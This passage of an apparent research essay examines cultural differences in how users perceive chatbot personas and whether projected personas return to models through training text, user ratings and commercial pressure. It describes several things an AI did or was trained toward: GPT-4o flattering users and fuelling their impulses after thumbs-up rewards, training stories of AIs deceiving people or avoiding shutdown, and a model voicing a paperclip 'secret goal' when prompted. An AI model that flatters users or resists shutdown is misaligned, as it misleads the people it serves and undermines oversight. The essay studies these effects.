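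The differences might also come from how people use the rating scale, since people in some countries are more willing than others to choose its ends. Suppose that in each of two countries, 75% of people lean towards "humanlike" and 25% towards "machinelike". If everyone in the first country chooses the mild answers, 4 and 2, the average is 3.5. If everyone in the second chooses the extreme ones, 5 and 1, the average is 4.0, half a point higher even though people's leanings are the same.

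Schimmelpfennig and colleagues don't report a check for this, but their standard deviations provide some evidence. In the example, the second country's answers would be twice as spread out as the first's, but in the real data, the higher-scoring group's answers were slightly less spread out than the lower-scoring group's. A preference for extreme answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Politeness is harder to rule out, because if people in some countries regard "humanlike" as a compliment and don't like to criticise a product to its makers, their average would rise without their answers becoming more spread out.

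One remedy would be to have everyone rate the same few reference texts, such as an automated bank message and a letter from a friend, before rating the chatbot. If Brazilians rated the bank message as more humanlike than Germans did, at least some of the difference would come from how they use the scale. Differences in scale use are less of a problem for Study 2, which compared people within the same country. They could change how large a design's effect looked, but they couldn't create an effect.

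### One design in several countries

In the two experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in countries such as Brazil and India found the chatbot more humanlike than people in countries such as Germany and the United States did. This difference was nearly twice the effect of changing the chatbot's name, picture, timing, tone and warmth all at once. A company would need a redesign with a much larger effect to make its chatbot seem as humanlike to Germans and Americans as it already does to Brazilians and Indians.

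The same redesign can also change perception by different amounts in different countries. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the six countries, but they are a good reason not to rely on a worldwide average or assume that a persona tested in the United States will work in Japan.

A developer could set the persona separately for each language, and in some languages has to make choices that English doesn't require. A Japanese assistant needs a suitable word for "I", if it uses one at all, and a Polish one needs to use masculine or feminine verb endings consistently. But people who share a language can belong to different cultures. A persona designed for English would be the same in Lagos and Chicago, where users may perceive it quite differently.

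## Whether projected personas return through training data and feedback

A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a patient older brother may affect the replies in their own chats. If that idea also got into the next model, everyone who used it would meet a persona that some users had made up.

The personas users project onto assistants could return to models in three ways. People write about AI online, and developers train new models on that text. People rate an assistant's replies, and developers use the ratings in post-training. Users also protest and cancel subscriptions, which influences what companies release. Each can change a model's character, but it is much less clear that they pass on the personas users project rather than what users like or dislike about the assistant's actual replies.

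### Stories about AI in the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text portrays AI. They trained four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with those about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's invented documents, AIs facing an important decision behaved badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In the other's, they behaved well, often after considering the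 bad option.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always one that would help an AI with goals of its own. Before post-training, the models chose it this often:

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
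| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect and only in the scenarios they covered.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. However, the bad examples had a lasting effect in some versions where the researchers added them later in training.

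Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign and benign ones make it more benign. The main experiment supports only the claim about benign descriptions. The models were also far weaker than current assistants, had simpler post-training, and answered two-option questions rather than holding conversations. Still, the experiment is good evidence that text about AI can affect an assistant's character even after post-training.

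A model can learn a persona's behavior from descriptions alone. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. These statements are closer to what users write when they describe ChatGPT online. If enough web pages described a particular assistant as a sarcastic man, a later model with that assistant's name might become more sarcastic.

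### Models that repeat what people say about AI

Some models repeat well-known stories about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about the dangers of AI, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal. The prompt was leading because it supplied the idea of a secret goal, but it didn't mention paperclips. The researchers add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express the same goal.

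Models may also pick up habits from earlier assistants. Marks and colleagues expect that if a developer left an assistant's emotional expressions alone during post-training, it would mostly imitate expressions common in the pre-training text, especially those of previous assistants. The web presumably contains many conversations that users posted because a chatbot said something touching or strange. If a user got a chatbot to act like a devoted friend, and the conversation ended up in a training set, the next model could learn that assistants talk this way.

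If replies from public conversations are used to train a later model, projection could affect that model indirectly, because it would learn from the replies and not from what users imagined. This is only a plausible guess, since none of these studies traced a particular reply of this kind into a later model.

Private chat logs are a more direct source. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used conversations with its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers collected a million of the chatbot's replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation, and trained a second model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. They then gave the chatbot's model real users' messages as prompts, had it write several replies to each, and trained it towards the replies that scored best.

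In this method the model learns only from its own replies, so it doesn't learn to write what users write. If someone calls the chatbot "she", that word is just part of the text the model responds to. What the user imagines can still matter, because it may affect which replies get a heart.

### Thumbs up for flattery

OpenAI's best-known problem with user ratings came from an update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

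OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that post-training combines several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

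Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Because the trial measured much the same thing as the reward, it was not an independent check for problems with the reward.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. But a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so a developer who ignored these ratings would lose useful information.

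The episode shows that what users like can change a model's character in a way the developer didn't intend. It isn't clear that projection played a part, since someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up may just enjoy being flattered. For a projected persona to return this way, users would have to reward a reply because it suited the friend or adviser they already had in mind.

### Who gives the hearts

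In Meta's experiment, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues noticed that hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding", and that people often gave them at the end of a conversation. People who treat the chatbot as a friend may therefore have had far more influence on the reward than people who use it to check a recipe.

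The researchers compared three versions of the model that had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but gave predicted hearts a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the zero-weight version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28% more. If the starting rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase would raise the number of hearts per 10,000 messages from 10 to about 13.

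Most visibly, the model became more positive and "bubbly". When the researchers optimized too heavily for hearts, it began to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The gain was a few extra hearts per 10,000 messages, but everyone who used that version could see the change in tone, including people who had never given a heart.

Of the evidence here, this probably comes closest to showing that a projected role can return to the model. But the researchers didn't ask users how they saw the chatbot. Some may have thought of it as a friend, while others may have reacted with a heart just because they liked a restaurant tip.

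Companies that want to keep their users have a reason to use such signals. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. This correlation doesn't show that a bubblier model keeps people coming back.

### How a slight preference can grow

Even a slight preference can change a model a good deal if most raters share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses a gentle, apologetic style in 20% of its replies, and raters prefer that style to a plain one in 55% of comparisons. A common way to turn such comparisons into rewards gives a reward difference of

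$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

In an idealised version of preference training, the odds of the gentle style then change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds of the gentle style by a factor of about 7.4, from 0.25 (20% against 80%) to about 1.85, so the model now uses that style in about 65% of replies.

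The result depends on whether the raters agree. In this table, each rater prefers one style or the other in 55% of comparisons:

| Raters | Overall preference for the gentle style | Share of gentle replies, β = 0.1 | Share of gentle replies, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean towards it | 55% | 65% | 27% |
| Three quarters lean towards it, one quarter away | 52.5% | 40% | 23% |
| Half lean each way | 50% | 20% | 20% |

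When raters are evenly split, their preferences cancel and the model doesn't change. If one user imagines a mother and another a drill sergeant, for instance, neither has much effect. But a shared projection can enter the model. If most users expect an assistant to be male and reward replies that fit, the model could come to sound more masculine.

Repeating the process makes the effect larger. If the developer starts the next round from the trained model and raters still prefer the gentle style in 55% of comparisons, the style's share rises from 65% to 93%, though raters might well tire of it before then.

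Han and colleagues also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, but the formula wouldn't predict their results exactly because they combine several rewards and train on the best of four replies.

Opposed preferences may also fail to cancel out, because people who want a friend might rate replies far more often than people who want a tool. A model can also learn to use different styles for different requests. Suppose raters prefer blunt replies about football because they imagine the assistant as a man, and gentle replies about a breakup because they imagine it as a woman. These preferences might cancel out across all requests, but the model could still learn both and so reinforce the stereotypes users already bring to those subjects. People may also want a gentle reply about a breakup for reasons unrelated to gender, and it's impossible to tell the two reasons apart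 from the ratings alone.

### The goblins

A case at OpenAI shows how a trait can spread from one persona to others and then into later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced much of this to Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities at the time. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses. The reward OpenAI had used to train the Nerdy style favoured replies that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem.

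OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI had also used its models' replies as examples for further training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit could then reinforce itself, because a model that mentions goblins produces more of these examples.

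OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

The loop started with a persona that OpenAI had designed rather than one that users had projected, but the mechanism doesn't depend on where a trait comes from. If users' ratings had favoured a motherly tone in emotional conversations, the tone could have spread to other conversations in the same way. It might also have been harder to find, because a company can't detect a tone by searching its data for a single word, as it can with "goblin".

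### The protests over GPT-4o

Users can also influence a model by putting commercial pressure on the company. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to restore the model for paying Plus subscribers and said that OpenAI would consider usage when deciding how long to keep it.

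*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and some did both. A few users had given the model a name and a gender. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote. Another regretted not being able to say goodbye to Hugh, "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid".

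OpenAI didn't design the characters Rui and Hugh, so users were protesting partly on behalf of personas they had helped create. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag have reason to write dramatically.

Users also had other reasons for campaigning. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could have two reasons. Users can object to losing a product they paid for without thinking of it as a person.

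OpenAI changed its later models in response to user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that GPT-5 would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often because users had found it too cold. OpenAI (2026) said in January that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It cited improvements in personality and new controls for style and warmth.

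This is the clearest evidence that users' attachment to one model affected the character of the next. However, only general warmth came back, not specific characters such as Rui or Hugh. Protesters had different characters in mind, but most could agree that they wanted a warmer model, and a company can act on one shared demand much more easily than on thousands of separate ones. The result resembles the calculation above, in which opposed preferences cancel out, although here people at OpenAI decided what to keep.

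Even the demand for warmth may have been based on a mistaken view of the newer models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" but, as its title suggests, disputes that the models had become less empathetic. If that is right, users may have been reacting to a different change, such as phrasing, or to the loss of a familiar partner. OpenAI would then have adjusted the persona its models expressed partly in response to a misperception of it.

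OpenAI also adjusted its models' tone in both directions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22, 2026, then "more measured and grounded in tone" on February 10. Three days later it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite another backlash that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed in part to the newer model's colder personality.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand, since the model had returned only for paying customers, and they had to select it. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and even 0.1% of that is half a million people.

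The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (October 2026) described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, users could keep their companions without persuading the company to build another warm model.

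Such attachment extends beyond GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that about 200 people held for Anthropic's Claude 3 models in a San Francisco warehouse, days before the GPT-4o protests began.

### What no one has traced

None of these studies or company accounts traces a projected gender or role from users' perceptions through training and into how users perceive a later model. Tice and colleagues tested how descriptions of AI affected a trained model's behaviour, but they wrote the descriptions themselves. Han and colleagues showed that training on users' heart reactions made a model's tone bubblier, but didn't measure what users perceived before or after. Lai found users who had given GPT-4o a persona, but didn't study later models.

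OpenAI's account doesn't show that users' approval made GPT-4o warm. That would be the first step in a loop in which the model's warmth led users to see a friend, and their protests then made its successors warm too. OpenAI says that it introduced the thumbs-based reward in the April 2025 update, which it withdrew before people tried to save GPT-4o in August. The August model may still owe some of its warmth to other kinds of user feedback, such as earlier tests.

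The amount of text is another reason to doubt that projected personas return through training data. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of invented documents even in the smallest version of their experiment. The posts that Wu collected would total about 6 million tokens, at a generous estimate of 100 tokens each. People write about AI in many other places, but only some of that text gives an assistant a gender or a role. A smaller amount might be enough to change something as simple as a pronoun, but Tice and colleagues didn't test this.

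Researchers could test the route through ratings by showing people the same replies and randomly assigning them to be told that the assistant is called Mark, that it is called Mary, or nothing about its name. If the name changed which replies people preferred, the raters' expectations would explain the difference, because the text would be the same. The researchers could then train a copy of a small model on each group's ratings and have new people, who don't know about the names, judge the copies' replies. If the copy trained on the "Mary" group's ratings seemed more feminine to them, a projected gender would have passed from raters to a model and on to other users.

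Testing whether projected personas return through training text requires a different experiment. Researchers could repeat the work of Tice and colleagues with documents that always call the assistant "she" and see how the trained model describes itself. Polish or Hebrew would suit this experiment better than English because their verbs have gendered endings.

### How developers break the loop

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text worked much better than filtering it. Adding the stories came with a small drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability. Anthropic has also trained on such stories, and Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model of what an AI can be like. These methods give the AI other ideas to draw on, though the public's ideas about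 AI remain in the training text.

The main defence against projection returning through ratings is to limit how much they count. Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and its researchers thought the lower weight on hearts struck a healthier balance than the higher one. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over personality problems even if users seemed to like the model. These measures should help with flattery, but they probably wouldn't catch a model that slowly became more masculine or more motherly unless someone measured that too.

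OpenAI has also tried to limit how the assistant responds to roles users give it. In October 2025, it added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. According to the release notes, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if someone sees the assistant as a companion. Users can still imagine a companion, but the model is supposed to encourage this less. This is in tension with the demand for warmth and might explain some of the changes in tone.

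Personality settings can satisfy users who want different things. OpenAI acknowledged after the flattery episode that one default can't suit everyone. If people who want a warm friend can choose one, the company has less reason to make the default warmer for everyone else. But the references to goblins started in an optional personality and later appeared for users who had never chosen it.
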